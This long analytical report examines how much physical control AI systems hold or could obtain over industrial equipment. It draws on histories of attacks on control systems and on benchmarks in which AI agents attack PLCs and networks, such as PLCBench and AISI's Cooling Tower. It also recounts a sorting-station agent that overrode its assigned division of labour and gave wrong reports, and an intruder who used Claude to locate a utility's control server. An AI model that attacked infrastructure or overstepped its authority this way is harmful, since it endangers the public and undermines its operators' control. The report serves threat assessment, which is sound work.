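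Scheduling software that directs human drivers fails the first question. Its output goes to a screen, and the driver steers and brakes. The driver can refuse a dangerous route, and a dispatcher can give the load to someone else. The software therefore only advises on how the vehicle is used, even if a driver who ignored it would soon lose their job. But the goods still go where the software sends them, so the drivers belong in the separate count of people who take instructions from AI systems. If the company switched to driverless lorries, the same software would count as controlling vehicles.

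The last case is an agent that operates factory machines through a tool interface, a set of functions the language model can call, such as "move plate" or "insert block". *LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Control for Skill-Based Smart Manufacturing* (Köhle, Anicic and colleagues, 2026) tested three ways of organising such agents in a simulated factory with a conveyor and six stations. Averaged across nine tasks, the three designs completed between 87 and 93 percent of runs.

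In one task, a section of conveyor had failed but kept reporting success. Nobody had programmed a response to the fault, but a design with a central coordinating agent found a way around it in all ten runs. A single agent in charge of every machine did so in only four.

These agents act without approval for each movement. A filter removes actions that are physically impossible at that moment, such as inspecting a plate that isn't in the inspection station. This fixed limit is weak because many harmful actions are physically possible. The equipment was simulated, so the agents don't add to a count of real machinery. As an alternative for real factories, Köhle and colleagues suggest that the agents write a production program and test it in simulation, and that an engineer then approve it. That would move the same agents down the scale to action after approval.

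### AI that builds the control system

Yokogawa's controller computes control actions inside a system that engineers designed, but other AI systems can do the engineering too. In *AI-Native Industrial Control Systems*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) propose that agents work out what a task requires, write the control program, prepare the computer that will run it, install it, and revise it when the task changes. Once installed, the program follows fixed logic, so a language model doesn't have to decide each movement.

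The test used a small sorting station with a robot arm and a conveyor. Two agents, one coordinating and one responsible for the robot, built a program that put blocks into storage slots in order. For the next task, sorting by colour or shape, a third agent added a camera and the agents revised the program. A further revision picked up only cubes.

The agents made several mistakes. The robot agent was supposed to write the robot's code, but the coordinating agent wrote it until it was explicitly reminded of the instructions. The coordinating agent also blamed a communication fault on the wrong settings until an outside request led it to inspect the raw data, and it found that its program was reading five bytes of a six-byte reply. A report also concluded that the program would miss no sensor signals because the program had told the conveyor to stop, but no one had checked how long the conveyor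 took to stop.

Such mistakes are mostly a nuisance on a sorting station. The first mistake is the most relevant to control, because a written division of authority failed until something outside the agent corrected it. Liu and colleagues present a demonstration and give no failure rates, so it's unclear how often this would happen.

There is a good case for giving engineering agents more weight than controllers. A controller affects only its own valves, but an engineering agent can shape equipment at many sites for years and may also write the limits that other systems operate within. The main argument against giving them more weight is that people can inspect and test the fixed program an engineering agent produces before it runs. The program also can't adapt when someone interferes, and a separate safety system can still stop the machine.

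If an engineer reviews and installs each revision, the agent needs approval to act, and the quality of the review matters most. If the agent can install revisions itself, it can change the limits, so it should count for more than many controllers that can't. The sorting agents were close to the second case because they could rewrite the station's control logic, although people had configured their permissions and the computers they could use.

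### Narrow controllers and general agents

A learned valve controller poses little takeover risk. The one at Yokkaichi cannot send messages, hire people or find out that other plants exist, and a thousand controllers like it could not coordinate. *STAMP/STPA informed characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) quotes the 2025 International AI Safety Report's definition of loss of control, which refers specifically to "general-purpose AI systems". Narrow controllers can still cause accidents, and Barrett and colleagues stress that a system can become hazardous even when each AI in it works exactly as trained.

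An inventory can't rely on vendors' labels to tell the two apart. Gas Processing News' *Aramco and Yokogawa commission multiple autonomous control AI agents* (2025) describes several "agents" that jointly control acid gas removal at the Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia, but these use the same learning method as the Yokkaichi controller and are not language models. *Integrating Large Language Model Agents with Digital Twins for Industrial Autonomous Systems* draws a more useful distinction between systems that follow predefined logic in predictable conditions and systems that can reason about an unfamiliar situation. Learned controllers fall somewhere in between. Yokogawa says its own can handle new situations "to a certain extent", but only for the process they were built to run.

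Narrow controllers start to matter for takeover scenarios when a general agent supervises or reprograms them. An agent that can change a controller's set point or replace its software effectively controls the equipment too. The combination may be more capable than either part, since a language model might be too slow to keep a fast process stable but could decide what the process should do and leave the stabilizing to the controller.

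An inventory should therefore record who or what can change each narrow controller's targets and software. If only a plant engineer can, the controller is a minor entry. If one vendor's agent can update the controllers at a hundred plants, the inventory should list them all under that agent, because counting them separately would make them look more independent than they are.

### Human responsibility and fail-safe design

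In their December 2025 guidance, CISA, Australia's cyber security agency and seven other agencies write, "Ultimately, humans are responsible for functional safety." Functional safety means preventing physical harm to people and property. The agencies advise against using language models for safety decisions because the models can produce false but plausible information, which might lead operators to run equipment in unsafe conditions.

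It also urges caution with AI that directly influences control, because a problem can escalate before operators notice it. It recommends using safety thresholds, readings from alternative sensors or other triggers to bring a person into the decision when AI is rewriting control logic. These measures would have been relevant to the sorting station, where the agents' own reports were sometimes wrong.

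Fail-safe design means a process should return to conventional automation or manual operation when its AI system fails. CISA and its partners want owners to decide in advance how poor the system's output must be to trigger this switch, and to have emergency plans that include ways of bypassing or replacing the AI. *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* (2025) adds that people should be able to intervene after a fault with the finest possible control.

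Manual fallback also depends on people keeping their skills, which heavy reliance on AI may erode, according to the guidance. At Yokkaichi, conventional automation never managed the two valves, so if the AI is stopped, someone presumably has to go back to adjusting them every 15 minutes. After four years of automatic operation, newer operators may have had little practice at this.

The guidance would also make AI control easier to measure. Owners who follow it would list their AI components and everything that relies on them, and would log AI decisions under an identity separate from those of human users and other machines. These records would show which systems send commands and how often people override them. But the guidance is voluntary, so owners don't have to keep these records.

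## When breaches of industrial control had physical effects

An AI system that can send commands to pumps has some physical power, but the number of pumps it can reach doesn't measure how much. The best evidence comes from cases where people broke into industrial control systems. Such break-ins go back more than 25 years, and investigators have often worked out what the intruders could reach, what stopped or broke, and how long service took to recover.

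A few of these intrusions did serious damage, but many had no physical effect, which suggests that access to control software does not amount to physical power.

### Intruders who understood the machinery

In early 2000, a man disrupted the sewage pumps of Maroochy Shire, in the Australian state of Queensland, for about three months until police arrested him. He had worked for the contractor that installed the control system for the council's 142 pumping stations, then resigned and failed to get a job with the council. He had equipment that could send commands to the pumps, and his interference stopped pumps and kept alarms from reaching the control room. Because the system was new, engineers first suspected a bad installation.

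By then he had spilled 800,000 litres of raw sewage, about a third of an Olympic swimming pool, into parks, rivers and a hotel's grounds. He also locked an investigator out of the network for a time, according to *Maroochy Water Breach*, an entry in MITRE ATT&CK's public catalogue of attacks. *Malicious Control System Cyber Security Attack Case Study*, by Abrams and Weiss, describes him as a knowledgeable person attacking a specific target. Idaho National Laboratory's *Precursor Analysis Report* (2022) classes the case as an insider attack, although he no longer worked on the system.

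The makers of Stuxnet, widely believed to be the United States and Israel, started from outside and needed far more preparation. They worked on the malicious program for years and reportedly tested it on gas centrifuges of the type used at Iran's Natanz uranium enrichment plant. Stuxnet got into the plant's centrifuge controllers and damaged the centrifuges while the operators' screens showed normal readings. Around the end of 2009, Iran took about 1,000 of the plant's roughly 9,000 centrifuges out of service, and outside analysts think Stuxnet had wrecked many of them. Iran replaced the machines and went on enriching uranium. Security researchers discovered Stuxnet in June 2010, and once researchers had published what it did, it was of little further use against Natanz.

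In a more recent case, an intruder destroyed the refrigeration compressors at an Israeli food producer. Engineers spent most of a week rebuilding the system, partly because the new compressors didn't match the old ones. Help Net Security's *What stops attackers wrecking industrial plants is knowing how* attributes the damage to the intruder's understanding of refrigeration, since sending a command to an industrial controller has been easy for years. ZionSiphon's developers, who aimed their malicious program at Israeli water plants, apparently lacked that kind of knowledge. They never finished the part meant to operate the equipment, and a mistake elsewhere made the program delete itself.

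Attackers can also do harm without access to machinery, by corrupting the information engineers rely on. Help Net Security describes fast16, a sabotage program with components from 2005 that falsified the results of engineering simulations. Some of its functions ran only during calculations relevant to nuclear weapons. Nobody has published evidence of a physical effect, but engineers who trusted the results could have built something that didn't work. A count of controlled equipment would not include this kind of influence.

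### Blackouts in Ukraine

On 23 December 2015, intruders cut power to about 225,000 customers of three regional electricity companies in Ukraine by opening circuit breakers remotely. They had been in the companies' networks for at least six months. They also damaged control-room computers, so operators couldn't close the breakers remotely. Crews drove to the substations and closed the breakers by hand, restoring power within about six hours. The companies worked without some of their remote control for months while they repaired the control systems.

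A second attack, in December 2016, was technically more ambitious but had a smaller effect. It cut power to part of Kyiv for about an hour through a single substation, and staff again restored the supply by hand. The security company Dragos later concluded that the attackers had also tried and failed to cause equipment damage that could have kept the substation out of service for much longer.

Russian hackers caused another outage in October 2022. According to SecurityWeek, the security company Mandiant traced the operation back several months and found that the outage coincided with mass missile strikes on Ukrainian infrastructure. The missiles did far more damage to the grid because they destroyed equipment that took months to replace, while a breaker opened remotely usually still works.

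### An attack on a safety system

In 2017, hackers reached the separate safety system of a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia. Investigators named the hackers' malware Triton. The hackers had reportedly been in the company's networks since 2014. US prosecutors later charged an employee of a Russian research institute and said the malware was designed to allow physical damage.

The safety controllers shut the plant down twice that year, in June and August. Staff treated the first shutdown as an equipment fault and restarted the plant. After the second, investigators found the program.

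No explosion or toxic release followed, partly because the safety controllers were designed to shut the process down when they detected a fault in themselves. But the intruders had caused that fault by mistake. More careful intruders might have left the plant running without working protection, and its staff would have had no reason to look for them. A safety system that runs on software can therefore fail in the same way as the control system it is meant to back up.

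### The attack on Polish energy sites

On 29 December 2025, during cold weather and snowstorms, hackers attacked energy sites across Poland. The *Energy Sector Incident Report* by CERT Polska, the national cyber-incident team, describes attacks on at least 30 wind and solar farms, a manufacturing company, and a heat and power plant that supplies nearly half a million customers.

At the wind and solar farms, the attackers damaged the devices that grid companies use to monitor and control the sites. The companies lost contact with the farms, but the farms kept generating electricity. CERT Polska thinks the attackers had enough access to interrupt generation. Stopping all 30 farms would not have destabilised the Polish grid at the time.

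The large heat and power plant's machinery wasn't damaged either. Intruders had been exploring the plant's network since the spring and were particularly interested in industrial automation, though CERT Polska couldn't fully confirm that the same group was responsible throughout. When the attackers tried to destroy the data on the plant's computers, its security software blocked them.

The intruders got further at a smaller plant, which supplies heat to about 50,000 people. CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Analysis of the 29 December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* reports that they explored its network for about a week. Then, at about 7 a.m., they stopped several PLCs, which shut down a steam turbine and a water treatment system. The operators had begun to recover by 7:30, although the intruders stayed in the network until after 10. The operators reset the PLCs and reloaded their programs from backups.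 Customers did not lose heat or electricity.

The plant's owner didn't know the plant had been attacked. Maintenance was under way that morning, so the owner blamed the contractor's engineers and reported the failure only for information. CERT Polska investigated further because it knew about the other attacks, and took more than three months to establish what had happened. It is still unclear who was responsible. CERT Polska suspects a group linked to Russia's security service, the FSB, but The Hacker News (2026) reports that the security companies ESET and Dragos pointed to a different group.

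### Water systems in the United States

US agencies have linked a longer campaign to Iran. *Iranian-Affiliated Cyber Actors Exploit Programmable Logic Controllers Across US Critical Infrastructure* (FBI, CISA and partner agencies, 2026) dates it to at least March 2026 and lists water, energy and local government among the targets. The intruders altered control programs and falsified what operators saw on their screens. Some changes disabled alarms and shutdown functions, so equipment could become unsafe without anyone noticing. But the agencies found operational disruption and financial loss only "in a few cases". A similar campaign that began in November 2023 compromised at least 75 devices.

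A larger wave of attacks hit water utilities in late July 2026. It shut down the well and the treatment plant in Braham, Minnesota, a town of about 1,700 people. According to Tenable's *Coordinated "cyberattack" on U.S. water utilities*, public works crews restarted the plant in about two hours. In Clayton County, Georgia, where the water authority serves 300,000 people, water pressure fell and the authority told customers to boil their water. Al Habtoor Research Centre's *Iran's Water Signal* reports that service returned within hours.

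Sources measure the size of this wave of attacks differently. The FBI and EPA's *Malicious Cyber Actors Targeting Water and Wastewater Sector Internet-Facing Programmable Logic Controllers* (2026), a public warning dated 30 July, mentions reports from utilities in at least seven states. *The Cyberattacks on the U.S Water Sector and the Iran Question*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, gives at least 12 states and 100 municipalities. Small Wars Journal's *Mapping Iran’s Cyberattack on American Water Infrastructure* (2026) relays a breakdown by state, with 36 attacks in Minnesota and nine in Michigan. The headline of SecureWorld's *Over 100 U.S. Water Utilities Targeted in July Alone, CISA Confirms* refers to targeted utilities, some of which may not have been affected.

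OPB's *Are hacks of U.S. water facilities a new front in the Iran war?* (2026) mentions more than 150,000 US water and wastewater systems, so even 100 utilities would be fewer than one in a thousand.

The physical effects were mostly modest. Utilities reported lost pressure and flooding to the FBI and EPA. CISA also mentions boil-water notices and sustained manual operation, so some places evidently took longer to recover than Braham did. SecureWorld's *Coordinated Cyberattack Taps into Minnesota's Water Systems* found that no city in Minnesota had reported contaminated water, altered chemical levels or a prolonged interruption.

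CSIS credits this to utilities that quickly switched to manual control and backup water. It says these measures prevented flooding, which slightly overstates their effect, given what utilities told the FBI and EPA. But the two agencies agree that the harm depended partly on whether a utility could run its equipment by hand. It also depended on what the affected controllers did, since some only monitored equipment.

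The evidence that Iran carried out the July attacks is weaker than the evidence for the earlier campaign. A group believed to have links to Iran's Revolutionary Guard claimed responsibility, but CSIS noted that the US government had not confirmed the claim and that Iranian groups sometimes exaggerate their attacks for psychological effect.

In the same month, a small British power generator went offline for four days after an attack that sources quoted in the press attributed to Iranian hackers. Zorz (2026) reports in *Suspected Iran-linked attack knocked UK power plant offline for days* that this had no noticeable effect on the national supply. The outage was long compared with most of the others, but it may be weak evidence of the intruders' control over the machinery. According to Security Buzz's *UK Power Plant Cyberattack Comes Amid Wider OT Security Warnings*, it is unclear whether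 they stopped the generator or the operators took it offline after detecting them.

### Disruption without control of the machinery

In May 2021, criminals broke into Colonial Pipeline's office network, encrypted data and demanded a ransom. Investigators found no sign that they had reached the controls of the pipeline, which carries about 45 percent of the fuel used on the US East Coast. The company itself shut it down as a precaution and began restarting it five days later. Thousands of petrol stations ran dry, partly because drivers rushed to fill their tanks.

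In July 2024, a faulty update from the US security company CrowdStrike, not an attack, crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights because they couldn't check in passengers or assign crews, though the aircraft could still fly. Hospitals postponed appointments. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but technicians had to repair many of the computers one at a time, which took days.

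These two cases disrupted more people's lives than any of the deliberate attacks on machinery. Counting AI-controlled actuators would have given no warning of either, because a physical service can depend on billing, scheduling or security software that never sends a command to a machine. The CrowdStrike failure spread so widely because many organisations depended on one supplier. Such concentration would matter just as much if thousands of utilities ran the same AI model and received its updates on the same day.

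A case in Oldsmar, Florida, shows why not every reported attack should be counted. In February 2021, officials announced that an intruder had got into the water plant's computer and raised the set point for sodium hydroxide, a caustic chemical used to treat water, to more than 100 times its normal level. An operator saw the change and reversed it at once, and nobody drank affected water. For two years, articles and speeches described the case as a narrowly avoided poisoning. In 2023, the former city manager called it a "non-event" and said an employee had probably caused it. The FBI said it could not confirm that a targeted intrusion had started the incident.

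Even the original account was weak evidence of physical power. The water would have taken more than a day to reach customers, and officials said other checks would have caught the change in the meantime.

### The cases compared

| Case | What the intruder could reach | Physical effect and duration | Preparation | What ended it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maroochy Shire, 2000 | Sewage pumps | 800,000 litres of sewage spilled over about three months | Attacker had worked on the system | Arrest |
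| Stuxnet, disclosed 2010 | Centrifuge controllers | About 1,000 centrifuges out of service, though other causes may have contributed | Years | Discovery; Iran replaced the machines |
| Ukraine, 2015 | Controls of three electricity companies | About 225,000 customers without power for up to six hours | At least six months | Crews closed breakers by hand |
| Ukraine, 2016 | One substation | Part of Kyiv without power for about an hour | Probably months | Staff restored power by hand |
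| Triton, 2017 | A plant's safety system | Two emergency shutdowns | Reportedly about three years | Investigation after the second shutdown |
| Oldsmar, 2021 | Disputed; possibly no intruder | None | Unknown | Operator reversed the setting |
| Colonial Pipeline, 2021 | Office network | Pipeline stopped for five days | About a week | Company restarted the flow |
| CrowdStrike, 2024 | No intruder | Thousands of flights cancelled over several days | None | Supplier withdrew the update; technicians repaired computers |
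| Polish wind and solar farms, 2025 | Monitoring and control devices at 30 or more sites | None on generation | About three weeks at some sites | Generation never stopped |
| Smaller Polish heat plant, 2025 | PLCs | Turbine stopped briefly; no loss to customers | About a week and a half | Operators reloaded backups |
| Israeli food producer, reported 2026 | Refrigeration controls | Compressors destroyed; most of a week to rebuild | Unknown | Engineers rebuilt the system |
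| US water utilities, July 2026 | PLCs | Local pressure loss and some flooding, often for hours | Apparently little | Manual operation and backup water |
| British generator, July 2026 | Unknown | One small generator offline for four days | Unknown | Plant returned to service |

The table exaggerates how often access leads to a physical effect, because people rarely write case studies about intrusions in which nothing happened. Broader counts give a better idea. TrendAI reports that the UK's NCSC dealt with more than 200 incidents affecting critical infrastructure and its suppliers in a year. Help Net Security describes a review by the security company Kaspersky of roughly forty attacks on industrial organisations in the second quarter of 2026, only a handful of which reached the machinery.

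The same article cites a Cato Networks study of automated traffic to industrial devices. The study recorded more than 235,000 requests to read data over three months, while every attempt to change data came from a single machine.

In 2013, an intruder linked to Iran got into the control system of a small dam near New York City. He might have been able to operate the gate that releases water, but workers had disconnected the gate for maintenance.

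None of these figures gives a reliable rate. *A Review of Cybersecurity Incidents in the Water Sector* (2020) noted that nobody had compiled a comprehensive public record of attacks on water systems. Owners can easily miss or keep quiet about an intrusion that has no effect, which makes access look rarer than it is. They can also mistake an attack for an ordinary fault, as happened at Maroochy, at the Saudi plant and at the smaller Polish heat plant, which makes physical effects look rarer than they are. The gap between access and effect is wide enough that it would probably remain if both errors were corrected.

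The cases also fall far short of a takeover. The intruders caused disruption, but none of them kept a service running for their own purposes against its owner's wishes. Maroochy and Stuxnet came closest to lasting control. Both depended on the owners not knowing that someone else was controlling the machinery, because once they knew, they could shut the intruder out.

### Which limits AI could weaken

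Of the limits on attackers, the need for process knowledge is the one AI seems most likely to weaken. An intruder who wants to damage a refrigeration system has to understand refrigeration, and until recently that meant years of experience or long study of manuals. Experts quoted in *AI is making critical infrastructure easier to attack* (Sabin, 2026) say AI is reducing the time and expertise needed to understand specialised equipment, and hackers have already used it in attempted attacks on industrial systems.

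More knowledge would help attackers more with breaking equipment than with stopping it. The attackers at the smaller Polish plant stopped a turbine after about a week and a half, so their lack of expertise was already a weak defence against stoppages. The outage was short because the turbine still worked and the operators had backups. The Israeli food producer had to buy and fit new compressors, and a large grid transformer can take more than a year to replace. If AI gave ordinary intruders the knowledge to break equipment like this, outages that now last hours could last months, even if the number of intrusions stayed the same.

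AI could also reduce the work attackers must do at each site. In Poland, some attempts on the smaller plant's equipment failed, most likely because the attackers hadn't studied it well enough. An AI agent might notice such a failure and correct it, and many copies could work on different sites at once. Braham recovered in two hours because local workers could go to the plant, but a company with one crew and fifty affected sites would need much longer. Simple attacks can already spread widely, as they did across US water utilities, and the FBI and EPA think that similar equipment set up by the same outside contractors may have helped them spread.

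Some safety systems would withstand an AI agent better than others. Triton's makers showed that intruders can reach a safety system that runs on software, and an AI agent might avoid their mistake. But it could not remotely interfere with a spring-loaded relief valve that opens when the pressure gets too high, or a float switch with no network connection. Stored supplies and spare capacity also limit the harm, however skilled the intruder is. If a town has a day's water in its tank, losing a pump for two hours makes little difference.

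An AI system on a network also can't stop a worker from closing a breaker by hand. It could show the worker false readings, as Stuxnet did, or keep undoing repairs until somebody disconnected it. But once people cut the connection, they can keep operating the equipment by hand as long as enough workers know how. Intruders can do little to reduce the number of workers with these skills, although owners can let it shrink.

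Most of these cases are therefore a better guide to obtainable control than to granted control. An AI system that an owner has put in charge of a plant doesn't have to break in, and it may know the process better than the staff do. The owner knows the system is there and can switch it off, which Iran couldn't do with Stuxnet before anyone had discovered it. But the owner has to suspect the system first. At Maroochy, where the attacker already had the right equipment and knew the pumps well, engineers spent weeks looking for faults in the installation.

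## What AI agents can reach without being given control

Obtainable control is the control that AI systems could acquire without permission. It depends on how much equipment outsiders can reach over a network and how well AI agents can operate equipment that nobody has explained to them, and these two factors can change independently.

Internet scanning companies regularly publish figures on exposed equipment. The evidence on agents comes from laboratory tests, most less than a year old, and a few real intrusions.

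### How much equipment is exposed

Scanning companies contact addresses across the whole internet and record which ones respond like an industrial device. *2026 State of the Internet* (Censys, 2026) reports an average of about 134,000 devices in early 2026, up 4 percent from about 129,000 in 2024. More than 40,000 of them are in the United States. *2026 Global State of ICS/OT Exposure* (Umbelino, 2026) reports higher figures from another company, Bitsight. For most of 2025, Bitsight found around 170,000 addresses a month when it checked for the same 13 kinds of industrial connection as the year before, and around 180,000 when it added two more. A year earlier, the total had seemed on course to pass 200,000.

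Both companies' counts have therefore barely changed, but the actual number of systems is much less certain. An older comparison by the SANS Internet Storm Center found that two scanning services each detected more than 100,000 industrial systems, while a third detected 61,000. For one widely used kind of connection, the three counts were 54,770, 33,036 and about 6,300. These differences are far larger than 4 percent, so a change of that size is meaningful only if the same company counted the same way both times.

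Counts of exposed industrial devices are too high when they include honeypots, which are decoys that security researchers set up to see who attacks them. Mladenov, Erdődi and Smaragdakis (2025), in *All that Glitters is not Gold*, identified around 150,000 exposed systems and estimated that 15 percent were decoys in April 2024 and 25 percent in January 2025. If the total had stayed at 150,000, the number of real devices would have fallen from 127,500 to 112,500, and a simple count would have missed the drop. For some kinds of connection, up to 92 percent of the apparent devices were decoys. Filtering out decoys also introduces errors, because scanners can mistake real devices for decoys and decoys for real devices (*Analysis of Publicly Accessible Operational Technology and Associated Risks*, 2025).

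The same device can also appear several times in a count, because many industrial devices get a new internet address every so often. A pump that changes address each month could add twelve to a yearly total, so Umbelino prefers monthly counts.

A device that responds to a scanner won't necessarily accept commands. Some exposed services mainly report readings, such as the charge in a backup battery. Others control things that matter little to a takeover. Cloud Security Alliance's *Research Report* describes an earlier Censys survey in which more than half of 40,000 exposed US devices used connections typical of building controls, such as heating and lighting. The remaining 18,000 or so were more likely to run industrial processes.

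Other errors make the counts too low. A scan from outside misses equipment that an intruder could reach by first breaking into an office network, as attackers did in Ukraine in 2015. Some owners also don't know about all their connections, since contractors may have installed mobile modems without documenting them.

About 70 percent of the devices Censys found are on consumer and mobile networks. Public records for these devices often name the phone company rather than the owner, so a researcher who finds an exposed controller may not know who to warn. Researchers also can't easily tell whether a device in the count controls a town's only well or a garden centre's sprinklers.

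No one knows how many industrial devices exist in total, so it is hard to say what share is exposed. Umbelino uses industrial energy consumption as a substitute for that total. Britain has about 2,600 exposures and Portugal about 1,100, but by his figures Portugal has four times as many per unit of industrial energy use. He calls the measure coarse. A country with many small workshops will look worse than one with a few steelworks, even if owners in both are equally careful.

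But exposure can fall. Europe's share of the Censys total dropped from 36.5 percent in 2024 to 32 percent in early 2026, or roughly 4,000 fewer devices. Censys suggests that new European security rules may have contributed, but its data can't show whether they did.

### From a connection to a physical effect

An agent can use most of these devices only if it can work out how to operate them. The fullest measurement of that ability is PLCBench, the August 2026 test in which agents built on five language models attacked four commercial PLCs. Each PLC ran four simulated processes in turn: filling a tank, controlling a temperature, doing both at once, and balancing four connected tanks. The test ran each model three times on each of the 16 combinations of PLC and process, for a total of 240 runs.

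The agent received the controller's network address, a description of the process, a harmful objective and some readings from the plant. It had 100 actions to work out how to communicate with the controller and which stored values mattered. Zhou and colleagues scored each run from independent recordings rather than the agent's account.

| Stage reached | Runs out of 240 | Lost since the previous stage |
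|---|---|---|
| Found the controller | 191 | 49 |
| Read data from it | 142 | 49 |
| Changed a value | 141 | 1 |
| Changed a value that affected the process | 137 | 4 |
| Caused an abnormal state | 115 | 22 |
| Sustained the harmful objective | 75 | 40 |

Nearly all the failures happened before the agent could read from the controller or after it had changed a relevant value. Only five runs failed between those two steps. An agent that could read data could almost always change it too, partly because the laboratory controllers were deliberately set up to accept changes.

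The early failures depended heavily on the controller. Agents could read from two of the PLCs in nearly every run, but from each of the other two in only 12 runs out of 60. Unusual equipment is probably only a temporary defence for its owners. When Zhou and colleagues substituted a software controller that used one common way of communicating, agents changed a relevant value in all 60 runs and sustained the objective in 30.

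The last stage is the one to track over time, because a changed value may have no lasting effect. The controller's program may overwrite it, the process may recover by itself, or a safety device such as the hilltop tank's float switch may activate. In PLCBench, an abnormal state had to last five seconds to count, and the final objective had to be held for 30 seconds. More than a third of the runs that produced an abnormal state failed to achieve the final objective.

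Measuring only the earlier stages can also make models look more alike than they are. GPT-5.5 changed a relevant value in 40 of its 48 runs, less than twice as many as DeepSeek V4 Pro's 23. But sustaining the objective requires operating the process rather than just disturbing it, and GPT-5.5 did that in 38 runs while DeepSeek did it in five.

The other three models each sustained the objective in eight to 15 of their 48 runs. The overall success rate of 31 percent understates the danger because an attacker would choose the best model, GPT-5.5, which succeeded 79 percent of the time. GPT-5.5 succeeded at least once in all 16 combinations of controller and process, but did so in all three attempts in only nine of them.

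In 90 matched pairs of runs, agents sustained the objective 57 times with more detailed plant readings and 38 times with less detailed ones. The extra detail made no difference to whether agents could read from the controller. Zhou and colleagues recommend keeping detailed monitoring separate from permission to change anything. This affects AI systems that only give advice, because one that monitors a plant already has the kind of readings that would help it if it gained write access.

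These results don't show how likely an agent is to take over a working plant. The agents started with a network connection, and the plant was a simulation with a single controller, where no pump could jam or burst. Nobody was in a control room to notice the readings and intervene. Holding a process in a harmful state for 30 seconds also doesn't show that an agent could run it for months.

However, the test was harder because agents were limited to 100 actions and could not reprogram the controllers. Many of the runs that failed early had used all 100 actions. The test also predates OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

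Multiplying the 134,000 exposed devices by the agents' 31 percent success rate gives about 42,000, but this is not a reliable estimate of how many devices AI systems could take control of. The exposed devices include decoys and building thermostats, many may refuse changes, and the four PLCs are not a representative sample of the rest.

### Breaking in from further away

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, runs simulated attacks. One of them, Cooling Tower, is a seven-step attack on an industrial control system, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. GPT-5.5 failed to complete it in spring 2026, and Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* noted that no model had yet done so. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that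 a newer version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview then completed it in three of ten attempts.

The success came from an updated version of a model that AISI had already tested, so a count of new model releases would not have predicted it. The model succeeded in three of ten attempts, which is a small sample, and AISI describes its simulated networks as small and undefended, with the attacker already given initial access. The models also faced no penalty for setting off alarms, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Security Institute Advocates Security Best Practices After Mythos Test*. Cooling Tower and PLCBench both measured action, but completing an attack in a simulation is a looser standard than keeping a physical process in a chosen state.

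AISI has since published a harder test in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), using a simulated company network rather than industrial equipment. The network had stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. GPT-6.2 Astra broke into it in all 12 attempts, and GPT-6 Astra did so in all 11 of its attempts that finished. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had released in July, failed every time. The typical cost of a success fell from $429 with GPT-6 Astra to $168 with GPT-6.2 Astra.

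Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) lists several reasons to be cautious about the results. AISI had switched off the safeguards that limit hacking in the public versions. No security team was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models more access at the start than AISI intended. The results also don't show whether the models could operate a turbine, because Zero Energy simulates an office network.

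Intruders often reach industrial equipment through the office network, so an agent that can get through a well-protected office network could approach equipment that no internet scan would list as exposed. As agents improve, more equipment comes within reach even if scanning companies' counts of exposed equipment stay flat.

Recent growth in obtainable control has probably come almost entirely from more capable agents rather than more exposed devices. In February 2026, AISI estimated that the length of the hacking tasks models could complete, measured by the time a human expert would need, had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. That is roughly an eightfold increase, while the number of exposed devices rose by only a few percent. An annual count of exposed devices would therefore have missed most of the change. The increase doesn't mean that agents could reach eight times as much equipment,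 because it is an increase in task length and AISI's tasks cover only part of what a real attack involves.

### Tests by security companies

Booz Allen, an American consultancy, tested AI agents on real equipment in an isolated laboratory. *AI Agents Navigate Unfamiliar OT Systems and Move Equipment in Minutes* (Townsend, 2026) reports that the agents met every objective in eight scenarios and adapted when something blocked them. In one case, they got from a breach at the edge of the network to the industrial control network in just over 16 minutes. This is the most direct evidence that agents can break through to unfamiliar machinery and move it. But moving equipment is an easier standard than PLCBench's final stage, and eight scenarios are too few to estimate a success rate for other plants.

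The security company Frenos tested only planning, giving ten models information about possible industrial targets and asking them to plan the steps of an attack. Sabin (2026), in *AI is getting better at hacking power, water systems*, reports that the study included 2,520 attempts at complete plans. Three models succeeded about 90 percent of the time, while three others that Frenos also considered among the most advanced succeeded 18 to 32 percent of the time. The best foreign model with freely downloadable weights succeeded in 36 percent of attempts, and the best American one in 5 percent.

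None of these plans had to work on a machine. In PLCBench, 62 runs changed a value that mattered and still failed to sustain the objective, so even a sound plan may produce no lasting effect. The 90 percent figure may be less informative than the large differences between models, particularly the gap between the best models and those anyone can download and run without a company's safeguards. But Frenos didn't name the models, so other researchers can't check its rankings or repeat the test when new versions appear. Its co-founder says the setup was fairly simple and that better tools could have improved the results.

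Frenos and Booz Allen both benefit if owners of industrial equipment worry about AI. Frenos sells security, and Booz Allen introduced a product for misdirecting AI attackers alongside an earlier 2026 report on the threat, according to ExecutiveBiz. Their findings fit with AISI's and with PLCBench, so they shouldn't be dismissed, but tests by organisations with nothing to sell deserve more weight, especially for a figure that people will compare from year to year.

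### Real intrusions and accidental damage

Attackers have already used AI to look for industrial equipment. Between December 2025 and February 2026, an unknown intruder broke into several Mexican government organisations using Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's GPT models. One target was the water and drainage utility serving the Monterrey area. Dragos' *AI in the Breach* is based on more than 350 files from the intrusions, mostly attack programs that the AI had written.

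The intruder asked Claude to explore the utility's office network and had shown no previous interest in industrial equipment. Claude found a server connected to the control systems, recognised that it was important, and looked for a way in, but the attempts to log in failed. Dragos found no evidence that the intruder had breached the control systems.

The intruder showed no meaningful knowledge of industrial control, but within hours Claude had supplied enough to identify the right target. In earlier attacks, finding and understanding the equipment took much longer. This supports the worry that AI reduces attackers' need for process knowledge, but only for that first stage. The utility's login protection held, and it is unknown whether Claude could have operated the pumps.

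Dragos wrote that it hadn't observed attackers using autonomous AI to disrupt infrastructure, and that current models gave them no new industrial capabilities. Dragos sells industrial security, so it had little commercial reason to play down the danger. But its investigation covers events that ended in February 2026, before Mythos Preview completed Cooling Tower.

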